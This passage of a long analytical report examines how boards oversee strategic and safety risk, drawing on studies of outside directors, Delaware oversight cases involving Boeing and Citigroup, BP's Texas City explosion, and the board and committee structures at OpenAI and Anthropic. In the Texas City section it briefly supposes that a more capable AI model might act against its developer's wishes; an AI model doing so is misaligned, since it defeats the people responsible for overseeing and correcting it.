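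Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, studied companies that new rules had forced to add outside directors. Performance improved at companies where it was easy for outsiders to learn about the business, and worsened where it was hard. This is some of the best evidence that information asymmetry limits what a board can do, because the rules, rather than the companies' own troubles, had brought the outsiders in.

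How well the finding applies to AI developers depends on what counts as hard-to-get information. In a 2007 draft, Duchin and colleagues used financial analysts' forecasts as the measure. They treated information as easy to get if many analysts followed the company, predicted its earnings accurately and agreed with one another. By this measure, Alphabet would probably count as easy for outsiders to understand. But analysts mainly forecast profits, and a director who read all their forecasts would still not know how rivals would respond to an early release or what a larger model might be able to do. Information on such strategic questions is probably hard to get at every frontier developer. If so, adding outside directors could make decisions worse unless the company also made it easier for them to learn.

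Studies of the same reforms have found different average effects. The draft by Duchin and colleagues found no reliable effect across all companies, because gains at some offset losses at others. Tosun's *Changes in Corporate Governance* compared companies that had to add independent directors with others between 1998 and 2009, and found that the requirement reduced return on assets and sales growth. The studies' different methods and periods may explain the difference, but neither study supports adding independent directors at every company.

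They also leave open whether a company can make itself easier to understand. Duchin and colleagues treated the difficulty of getting information about a company as a fixed feature of it, and in their draft fewer than 2% of companies moved between the easiest and hardest groups in five years. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* examined companies that had to make their boards much more independent and found that information asymmetry changed afterwards, which suggests that companies can adjust how open they are to suit their boards. That result is more encouraging for a new outside director at an AI developer, who could ask for better information before concluding that the business is too hard to judge.

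### Younger and faster companies

The American studies use listed companies because they need share prices and public filings. OpenAI and Anthropic developed mostly without either. Their directors had no daily share price to show how investors judged a decision, and no published analyst forecasts to help them check management's account. The outside directors probably depended on executives even more than those in the studies did. Alphabet is much more like the companies studied, although few of those companies probably faced choices with such large effects on outsiders.

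Another difference is how quickly the companies' strategic choices change. In a typical year, the Israeli boards met 12 times and devoted little more than one agenda item to strategy. That may be enough for a port or a water company, whose main choices stay the same for years. A frontier AI developer could release two or three new models between strategy discussions, and each release might change what its rivals do, so a board on the same timetable would be discussing a situation that had already changed.

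Research-heavy companies may also need more from their directors in general. *Want to unlock value from intangible assets abroad*, an article from the Strategic Management Society, describes a study of acquisitions that considered directors' independence, expertise, shareholdings and freedom from too many other board seats. Investors tended to react better when the buyer spent heavily on research, but getting the full value from that research depended on how effective the board was across these qualities. A developer might therefore gain little from recruiting independent directors who were too busy or too inexperienced.

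Founders add a difficulty that the studies cover only briefly. In the draft by Faleye and colleagues, when managers owned ten percentage points more of the company, the chance that the chief executive would leave in a given year fell by about 2 percentage points, from an average of about 12%. Large shareholders can strengthen oversight. *Monitoring the Monitor*, from the European network of governance researchers ECGI, finds that directors have more incentive to work hard when institutional investors regularly watch them. Such investors have less influence where a founder holds most of the votes. At Anthropic, the LTBT's trustees could provide some of that pressure, but the study concerns investors with money at stake, which the trustees don't have.

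A founder can also have leverage over the board without owning many shares. The Israeli chief executive who treated a budget cut as a vote of no confidence got his way, though he was an appointee the state could replace. The same response from a founder would carry more weight, because staff and investors might leave with him.

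## Court records and accident inquiries: what boards of safety-critical companies tracked

Directors may put monitoring ahead of strategy partly because they fear lawsuits. In Delaware, shareholders can sue directors who never set up a way to hear about safety violations, but the legal risk is much lower for directors who approve a reckless bet or let one build up without discussing it. These lawsuits, along with accident inquiries, are among the few public sources on what directors had read before something went wrong.

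### Bad decisions and failures to watch

If a board approves a plan that ruins the company, a Delaware judge applying the business judgment rule presumes that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed the plan was in the company's interest. The judge reviews whether they followed a rational process and considered the important information reasonably available to them, not whether the plan was good. A Delaware court explained the rule in a 2009 case about the bank Citigroup, quoting an earlier opinion that even a "stupid" or "egregious" decision gives no ground for liability if the process was sound.

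Shareholders can challenge the process, but they have to show gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. Citigroup's charter also had a clause that freed directors from personal liability for carelessness. Such clauses are common, but they don't cover disloyalty or bad faith.

A separate line of cases deals with directors who did nothing. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had no duty to run a "system of espionage" against wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. *Caremark* (1996) changed this. The company's employees had allegedly broken a federal law on payments for referrals, and Chancellor Allen wrote that directors could be liable for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as not trying to set up a reasonable reporting system.

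In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court approved this oversight duty and said directors breach it if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either way, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Because the court treated such a failure as disloyalty, the charter clause does not protect the directors.

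*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders could sometimes meet this standard. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people and led the company to recall all its products (Atkins and Lockwood, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). Food safety was the company's central risk, yet according to the complaint the board had no committee for it and no regular way of hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead.

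### Where strategy falls in the law

Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors for breaching their duty of oversight after the bank took on too much risk in subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. The shareholders argued that the board had missed plain warnings, although most directors were supposed to be financial experts and sat on its risk committee. The court saw these as complaints about business decisions that had turned out badly. It doubted that judges could assess such decisions fairly, because people who know an outcome exaggerate how predictable it was. It dismissed all but one part of the case, according to Perkins Coie's *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009).

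*In re Citigroup* (2009), by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, argues that the Delaware court accepted a duty to oversee business risk in principle but made it almost impossible to enforce. In 2022 another Delaware judge noted that no court in the state had imposed liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme example.

Courts distinguish legal compliance from business risk, which is different from distinguishing operational from strategic risk. Strategic choices nearly always count as business risk, while operational failures can fall into either category, depending on whether a law applies. If a factory skips an inspection that aviation rules require, that is a compliance matter, but how much a company spends on cybersecurity is a business matter unless a statute or regulation sets the level. Many of the tests and safeguards in an AI developer's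 safety framework may therefore fall outside the board's oversight duty, except where disclosure laws require the company to follow what it has published.

A strategy loses its protection if it consists of breaking the law. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), shareholders alleged that a coal company's chief executive had knowingly ignored mine-safety laws to save money, and that the board had let him. The court found it conceivable that the company's leaders had acted in bad faith. A developer that knowingly broke a safety law to beat a rival might face a similar claim, but one that raced its rivals lawfully would not.

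Under these rules, directors face the least liability when their company drifts gradually into a race. The business judgment rule protects directors only if they inform themselves before deciding, so they have a reason to read a thorough analysis before voting on a large computing contract. If they never vote on whether to race, there is no decision for a judge to review, and since *Citigroup*, shareholders can do little about the board's failure to consider the question.

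### Why boards keep a paper trail

A claim over bad oversight belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Before the court lets shareholders bring it themselves and demand evidence for a trial, they must present specific facts suggesting that most directors are too exposed to liability to decide fairly. They get these facts mainly through Section 220 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain company records.

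Omissions from those records can hurt the directors. In a 2021 case about Boeing, the judge thought it reasonable to infer that if the records contained no evidence in the board's defence, none existed. In *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021), the law firm Weil Gotshal points out this inference and reminds directors to oversee the most critical product-safety risks at board level. In a companion article (2021), the firm adds that directors should document their efforts in a form the company can hand over to shareholders.

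The legal advice is sensible, but it may lead a board to build up its incident reporting long before it schedules an argument about whether the company should be in a race. A standing agenda item, a quarterly table of incidents and a note that the committee asked about them would all help the board in court. A record of an inconclusive argument about the race would not, and a shareholder's lawyer might quote it against the board.

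Delaware narrowed shareholders' access to company records in March 2025. Section 220 now lists the records they can normally inspect, which include board and committee minutes, annual financial statements, and materials directors received in connection with board actions. Shareholders generally cannot obtain emails or internal management reports. A court can order more only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. If a company kept no minutes, the court can order it to produce the closest equivalent.

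The amendments make formal papers even more important as evidence of what a board did. Read literally, however, the list does not cover papers for updates that called for no decision. The Israeli boards in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study heard about most business issues through such updates. The public learns little through Section 220 anyway, because only shareholders can use it and what they obtain usually stays confidential unless they sue.

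None of this prevents directors from examining strategy. The business judgment rule exists partly so that boards can take risks without worrying about hindsight, and directors face no legal danger for asking what a race might lead to. Successful oversight claims are also rare, and the *Caremark* opinion called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in company law for a plaintiff to win on. If a board neglects strategy, its lawyers' advice is at most part of the reason. But directors have only a few hundred hours a year for the job, so they tend to start with the work they might later have to prove they did.

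A PBC's directors have the same balancing duty in strategic decisions as in routine ones, so the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic can turn down a profitable release because of the danger to outsiders without breaching their duty to shareholders.

The law does little to make them do so. It treats a balancing decision as proper if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and someone of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. People outside the company have to rely on other laws, as California did when it sued OpenAI in 2026. At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit. Preparing the statement could prompt a board to discuss the company's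 direction, or the board could approve it as a routine report.

### Boeing before the crashes

Courts and investigators open a company's files after a disaster, so their records contain little about companies that ran their boards the same way and had no accident. If safety committees made no difference and half of all manufacturers lacked one, about half of the manufacturers that had disasters would lack one too. Strategic bets that succeed don't lead to inquiries. The records are good evidence of how a warning can fail to reach a board, but not of how often that happens.

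Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The placement of the engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing had added software to push it down. The software relied on a single faulty sensor and activated too readily, and Boeing had not explained it well enough to pilots or regulators. The aircraft came from a strategic choice in 2011, when Boeing responded to a new Airbus model by fitting new engines to an existing design.

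The shareholders who sued alleged that the directors had failed to oversee safety; they did not ask the court to judge that choice. Zurn (2021) allowed them to proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, taking the facts from their complaint and the documents attached to it, as judges do at this stage. No trial tested those facts. The directors objected in a *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the judge had seen only part of the record.

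From 2011 to August 2019, Boeing's board had five standing committees, covering audit, finance, pay, special programmes and governance. None of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. A director who had retired in 2011 said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on financial risk. It received yearly reports on compliance and on the legal department's investigations. It never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the start of the aircraft's development to its grounding in 2019.

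Boeing had several warnings during those years. Battery fires grounded the new 787 in 2013. The next year, accident investigators found that Boeing had made unfounded claims about the battery in its safety assessments. By 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had 13 pending or potential enforcement cases against the company. Boeing settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it did not improve. An ordinary reporting system can count incidents like these, so the trouble at Boeing began well before any question of strategy. Zurn concluded that the shareholders had made an adequate case that the board failed in both forms of its oversight duty, by having no reporting system for aircraft safety and by ignoring the warning from the first crash.

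The shareholders alleged that after Boeing bought its competitor McDonnell Douglas in 1997, the company shifted its attention from engineering to costs and fast production, and that the directors backed the change. Many of the directors had backgrounds in politics or finance. The account is plausible, but the shareholders were seeking money for the company's losses. If the account is right, the board accepted a strategy of fast production without a way to learn how it was affecting the aircraft.

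### Boeing with a safety committee

Boeing settled in November 2021. Under the settlement, the company was to receive $237.5 million, and it agreed to create an Aerospace Safety Committee, put at least three directors with relevant expertise on the board, and separate the jobs of chief executive and chair. A second lawsuit later made the new arrangements public.

On January 5, 2024, a panel known as a door plug blew off a 737 MAX as the aircraft climbed through 15,000 feet above Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The fuselage had arrived from its supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. To replace them, workers at Boeing's factory had opened the door plug by removing four bolts, which nobody put back. None of the workers on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs. Nobody recorded the removal or inspected the result.

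This time the board had been receiving many safety reports. According to *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), it met at least every two months and discussed aircraft safety every time. The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Its members saw a register of risks, reviews of recent incidents, measures of how much faulty work the factories had to redo, and updates on a programme for employees to raise concerns. The company also had a standing procedure intended to notify directors of a serious incident within 24 hours.

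The shareholders filled 95 pages with items from these reports and called nearly all of them red flags. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She found that much of the reporting was unrelated to the causes of the accident, and that the rest described general risks management was already working on. She agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She also worried that the shareholders' argument would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. The decision is fair to directors who had done what the previous settlement required. It also confirms that a large volume of operational reporting is a good legal defence, whether or not the reports cover the causes of the next accident.

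Two items in the audit committee's yearly compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 were closely related to the cause of the blowout. One was a warning that employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. In the 2023 report, management admitted that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that Boeing's remedies had not yet meaningfully reduced it. The other was a statement that Boeing had received letters of investigation and formal notices from the FAA. Since 2019 the FAA had taken numerous actions over Boeing's policy on removing parts, and a missing removal record was among the failures behind the blowout. But the shareholders did not allege that directors knew what the letters were about. A board can't identify the underlying problem from a report that lists regulators' letters without their subjects.

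At every board meeting, management also gave the directors an operational report that covered production targets alongside safety and quality risks in commercial aircraft. In April 2022 it forecast that the factory would be making 737 MAXs at a rate of 38 a month by the end of the year. By December it had pushed the date back to mid-2023, and it rated staffing, quality, supplies and the state of the factory as yellow or red risks. In April 2023 it told the directors that the target rate was "proceeding with manageable risk".

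Zurn saw the delays as a sign of good faith. She wrote that setting a monthly target is a business decision and that the shareholders had not claimed the targets broke the law. As far as the ruling describes them, the presentations dealt with what might stop the factory from reaching 38 aircraft a month. The directors may or may not have discussed whether a factory with so many new workers should aim for 38, and the ruling did not need to address that. After the accident, the FAA capped production at 38 a month and would not lift the cap until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality.

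The safety committee may still have been useful. It met within a day of the blowout, and some of its members were due to join a factory inspection that took place less than two weeks later. It may also have helped prevent other accidents, which would not appear in court records. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose law firm defended Boeing's directors, emphasise that the ruling defers to boards. The accident's investigators, however, traced it to "systemic nonconformance issues" in production.

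### Texas City and the wrong measure of safety

BP's board had safety figures showing improvement before the company's refinery in Texas City exploded on March 23, 2005, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigated the explosion, called it the worst industrial accident in the United States since 1990.

The agency also urged BP's board to commission an independent review. BP set up and paid for an 11-member panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety (preventing accidents such as slips and falls) from process safety (preventing leaks, explosions and similar plant failures). BP had worked hard on personal safety and greatly reduced its injury rate. The panel concluded that BP had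 mistaken the falling rate for a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

The injury rate could fall while the plant grew more dangerous because the two kinds of accident have different causes. Handrails and protective boots prevent falls but don't stop pipes from corroding. According to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*, consultants working for the panel found that the refineries had ignored critical pipes whose walls were thinning, had tested equipment badly or late, and had not learned from near misses. These problems don't raise the injury rate until something breaks.

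Counting explosions would not have helped either. Suppose a board thinks it equally likely that a refinery is safe, with one major explosion expected every 500 years, or dangerous, with one expected every 50. The safe plant has about a 99% chance of going five years without an explosion, and the dangerous one has about a 90% chance. After five years without one, the directors should lower their estimate that the plant is dangerous only from 50% to about 48%. When disasters are rare, a few years without one gives a board almost no information, so it has to look at conditions that precede them, such as overdue tests. Safety specialists call these leading indicators, as opposed to lagging indicators, which count harm already done.

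The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had been making a similar mistake. It concentrated on sites with high injury rates and gave less attention to the danger of major accidents, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. CBS News' *Probe Of 2005 BP Blast Cites Lax Oversight* reports that several people had died in accidents at Texas City over 30 years, but OSHA had carried out only one process-safety inspection there. An attentive BP director could therefore have compared the company's figures with OSHA's priorities and found nothing wrong.

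How much the board itself knew is less clear. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said that BP's senior executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and other information on process safety, according to Claims Journal (2007). The board needed a better source of information if the audits never reached it, but more reports would probably have changed little if the directors had received the audits and done nothing.

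Texas City also involved decisions made above plant level. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked OSHA to make companies assess how mergers, reorganisations, job losses and budget cuts would affect safety. These are strategic decisions, and their effects show up late in the injury rate, if at all. A board could approve a cut in maintenance, watch the injury rate fall for another three years and conclude that the cut had done no harm.

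AI developers could make the same error with different figures. Staff can count how often attempts to misuse a model get past its safeguards, because attempts are frequent. A falling count is good news about misuse, but it is weak evidence about whether a much more capable model would act against its developer's wishes. Such behavior may have quite different causes and may not have happened yet. The comparison with a refinery is limited because engineers know how pipes fail and which tests to run on them, while nobody has an equally reliable list of leading indicators for a new AI model.

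The panel wanted BP's board to appoint an independent monitor, who would report to the board every year for at least five years, and to publish yearly accounts of process safety, according to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*. The investigators asked for a director with expertise in process safety. By 2016 BP had added several, and the board's safety committee was evaluating both leading and lagging indicators, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2016). However, the monitor's work concerned BP's American refineries, while the Deepwater Horizon explosion, three years after the panel reported, happened on a drilling rig.

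## What developers' documents say reaches the board

The public learned what Boeing's and BP's boards had been tracking through investigations of fatal accidents. No inquiry has made an AI developer's routine board papers public. The main evidence of what its directors should receive comes from safety policies, a stock-market filing and an agreement with a state attorney general. These documents set out who must report to whom and who may halt which activities, but they do not show whether anyone sent a useful report or used those powers.

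Developers' documents are more useful for finding gaps in what management reports to the board. If no document requires management to tell the directors about a type of decision, the directors probably hear about it only when an executive chooses to raise it or when they think to ask.

### OpenAI's committee and the power to halt a release

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Three outside directors and the chief executive, Sam Altman, led the committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). The company had recently begun training its next frontier model, so the committee's first advice came too late to affect the decision to start training. That September, the SSC became an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, according to OpenAI's *An update on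 our safety & security practices* (2024).

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, places several layers of staff between a test result and a director. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes the route. Staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and planned precautions into a Safeguards Report. Both go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leadership, though the leadership can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Directors therefore have a broad right to ask for information, but the framework names no event after which management must inform them. The right is most useful to directors who already know that a report exists.

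A later agreement gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stronger powers. In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not objecting. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's. It can require precautions, including halting a release, even when the model is within the company's own risk limits. A contract between the Foundation and the company also gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced similar conditions, including advance notice to the state's attorney general of significant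 governance changes.

The committee's power to halt a release matters for strategic risk because it doesn't depend on a failed test. If members thought a launch would push rivals into releasing dangerous models of their own, they could stop it even if the model had passed every test, provided that this concern counts as a safety reason.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, points out that the company has not publicly explained what it means by "safety and security". Suppose management wants to train a model several times larger than the last one. It is unclear whether this is a safety and security matter. If it is, the Safety and Security Committee must approve it, and the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, because the memorandum bars them from weighing shareholders' financial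 interests. If it is an ordinary business matter, the company's board decides and may take investors' returns into account. Management is probably the first to classify the matter.

The memorandum also lists company actions that need the Foundation's written approval, including changing the mission, selling material assets, creating new shares that carry a vote on directors, and amending the governance guidelines. Starting a training run, ordering computing power and setting a release schedule are not on the list. These terms protect the company's purpose and ownership well, but under them the pace of development reaches the Foundation's board only if someone treats it as a safety issue.

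Kolter does not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and those of its committees. He receives everything the company regularly shares with its directors, plus any further information it gives them about AI safety and security. This prevents executives from telling the company's board about a danger without also telling the SSC's chair. But his rights cover only what the company's directors receive, so if a chief executive keeps a private doubt from a strict board, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts, Kolter won't hear it either.

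There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions or requests for data had delayed models many other times. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony and adds that Kolter recalled no pushback. This sworn, first-hand account rules out the idea that the committee exists only on paper. But the coalition notes that details of when and why the committee acted are lacking, so the delays may have been operational oversight, such as a few days for staff to finish a test. Holding a model back for months while a competitor takes the market would test the committee's authority much more.

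The committee may also lack the staff to investigate for itself. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the Foundation with the people and resources it reasonably needs, including access to advanced research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Not For Private Gain found no public sign, as of September 2026, that the Foundation employed anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, though such staff could exist without an announcement. If the Foundation has no such staff, the committee's part-time directors depend on the company's employees to explain its models.

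### Two boards with mostly the same directors

Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The Foundation announced that Christiano would also join the SSC and attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. His appointment met the memorandum's requirement that one more director serve only the Foundation within a year.

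The overlap spares the Foundation from relying on a summary, because directors who serve on both boards know what the company's board knows. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin found signs that outside directors knew less when boards moved work into committees without executives. A fully separate Foundation board might have the same problem.

Shared membership makes the Foundation's board less independent of the company's. If the Foundation's board reviews a decision that the company's board has approved, up to nine of its eleven members may have already voted for it. To reject it, they would have to reach a different conclusion as Foundation directors. The memorandum addresses this partly through annual training on the duties directors owe to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company officer helps teach the Foundation's directors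 when to put the mission ahead of the company's investors.

The overlap is less of a problem for routine safety reports, since a director who wants a serious flaw fixed will want that on both boards. It matters more for risky decisions about the company's direction, where the interests of investors and the public are most likely to differ.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic relies less on a committee than on control over who sits on its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an essay on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust's original design. The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which at first let them elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company met fundraising goals. When Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced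 that the trust's appointees had become a majority.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats in October 2026, shortly before the company listed its shares. Holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock elected one. The trust had a majority of four seats, but one was vacant, which left it with three of the six sitting directors. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties, so he would have had the deciding vote if the trust's three directors had opposed a release that the other three supported.

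Anthropic's governance rules changed again when it listed on the stock market. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, confirms that the LTBT elects and can remove the directors who make up a majority of the board. The seven co-founders received a single share, held through their own company, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. They can therefore outvote public shareholders whenever the founders agree with one another, and most public shareholders cannot influence the board's safety decisions by voting. The shares began trading on November 19, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

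Two of the directors are also top executives. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. The chair usually has the most influence over a board's agenda. Strategy seldom reached the agenda of the Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied, so control of the agenda may affect strategic oversight as much as control of the votes.

Observers disagree about how much the trust could do in a serious conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would run the company only after enough founders had left. According to loops, before the listing the company's certificate of incorporation gave shareholders no way to override the trust, so any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit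 Trust is powerless*, an older essay, warned that such an agreement could leave the trustees with little practical power even if its drafters meant well.

The trustees' independence is easier to establish. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined. Another trustee is Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may not be a drawback for strategic risk, because Bernanke has had to judge what happens when many firms take the same risk at once, although his experience is of little use for interpreting a test of a model's hacking skills.

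The trust's main power, choosing directors, works slowly. Trustees who dislike a planned release can advise the board, but to stop it they would have to persuade the directors they chose or replace them. Under the terms its designers described in 2023, the trust also gets advance notice of certain key company actions. This is much weaker than a veto, but it gives the trustees a chance to object before the company is committed.

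### What Anthropic's directors receive

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives directors more documents to read than formal decisions to make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined version 2.2, from May 2025. Under that version, reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose duties include approving training and deployment decisions. They share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust receives a deployment decision, the underlying safeguards report and any feedback before the company deploys the model.

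Directors can then object, but they see the proposal after the executives have settled on it. The policy doesn't require a board vote on the release or a comparison with other options, such as waiting three months. The Israeli boards, which nearly always received a single proposal, were in a similar position.

One reporting route to the board partly bypasses management. Employees can anonymously report violations of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer's own conduct can go to one or more directors. The route covers only violations, so it doesn't cover an employee's concern that the company is racing recklessly while following the policy.

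The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the LTBT, and these changes can involve large strategic choices. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3, which removed its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and published its reasons at length. Whether to pause when rivals won't is a major strategic question, but under the rules of version 2.2 it had to come before the directors as an amendment to a safety policy. Those rules don't show how long the directors discussed it or whether they considered an alternative.

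### Twelve safety frameworks compared

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. SaferAI, the organisation behind the paper, took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. A score of 0% meant the framework did not mention the matter, and 100% meant it met the highest possible standard. A phrase such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. One researcher initially scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

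Of the twelve companies SaferAI rated, only OpenAI, Naver and Anthropic received any credit for oversight by a board-level risk committee. OpenAI and Naver scored 90%, while Anthropic scored 25% because it had no designated committee. On a separate criterion for oversight bodies outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and ten companies scored 0%. The 25% therefore understates the outside scrutiny in Anthropic's policy.

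A board with the power to decide may also lack the information it needs to use that power. Naver's policy gives its board or risk committee the final decision, but the company scored only 10% for reporting risks to senior management and the board. Anthropic showed the opposite pattern, with 25% for the risk committee and 75% for reporting. OpenAI scored 90% and 75%, although the reports behind its 75% go to its internal advisory group. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Naver's directors have clear formal authority, but the company's policy does little to give them real authority.

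The frameworks are also vague about how much risk the company will accept, a question that the OECD assigns to boards. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining this, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. By contrast, ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model.

None of the large companies that develop frontier models alongside other businesses gives its directors a well-defined role in its framework. Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Meta's framework mentions a leadership team. At Amazon, a test result above a danger threshold goes to the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Microsoft delegates decisions to senior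 executives, but it has the best provision for internal audit. Internal auditors are one of the few sources inside a company that a board can consult without going through the managers in charge. Seven of the twelve frameworks don't provide for internal audit.

xAI, which is part of the rocket company SpaceX, scored 0% for reporting risks to senior management and the board. Its framework does commit to protecting whistleblowers. xAI revised the document in August 2025 and weakened several commitments by changing "would" to "may".

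Alphabet's, Microsoft's and Meta's directors may still discuss AI often, since they approve large budgets for it. But they also oversee businesses such as advertising, cloud computing or social media, and SpaceX's directors oversee rockets and satellites. Unless a rule brings a particular model or training run to the board, it competes with all of these for the directors' time.

A high score does not guarantee strong oversight, because SaferAI assessed whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was well designed or kept. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety document its framework had promised. Companies not at the frontier may also find it easier to promise a strong role for the board, because they are less likely to face a release that tests the promise.

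Some of the scores are also out of date because they predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI scored only the frameworks, so the scores leave out the SSC's powers under California's memorandum. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its model Astra neared the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The 2025 version did not mention the SSC's power to halt a release, so for most of a year OpenAI's main safety policy did not fully describe who could stop a model.

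### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. As enacted in 2025, the law requires the framework to describe the developer's internal governance, but it doesn't prescribe a board committee or a vote on releases. Its whistleblower rules require large developers to let employees report serious dangers anonymously and to share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

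The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its governance provisions go further than those of SB 53. A signatory can meet them by assigning oversight of large-scale risks to a board-level committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, responds to both sets of rules. It covers dangers such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks. This gives European regulators a responsible body in their jurisdiction, but the subsidiary's directors presumably don't decide which models the American company trains.

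OpenAI must send material changes to its framework to the SSC and the Irish board. The section on incidents has no similar rule. Under that section, staff judge how serious an incident is, notify the appropriate internal teams, investigate the cause and send any legally required report to the authorities by the deadline. The directors could therefore have only a right to ask about a serious incident that OpenAI must report to a regulator. OpenAI's separate incident plan may well require a report to the board, but the company has published only an outline of it.

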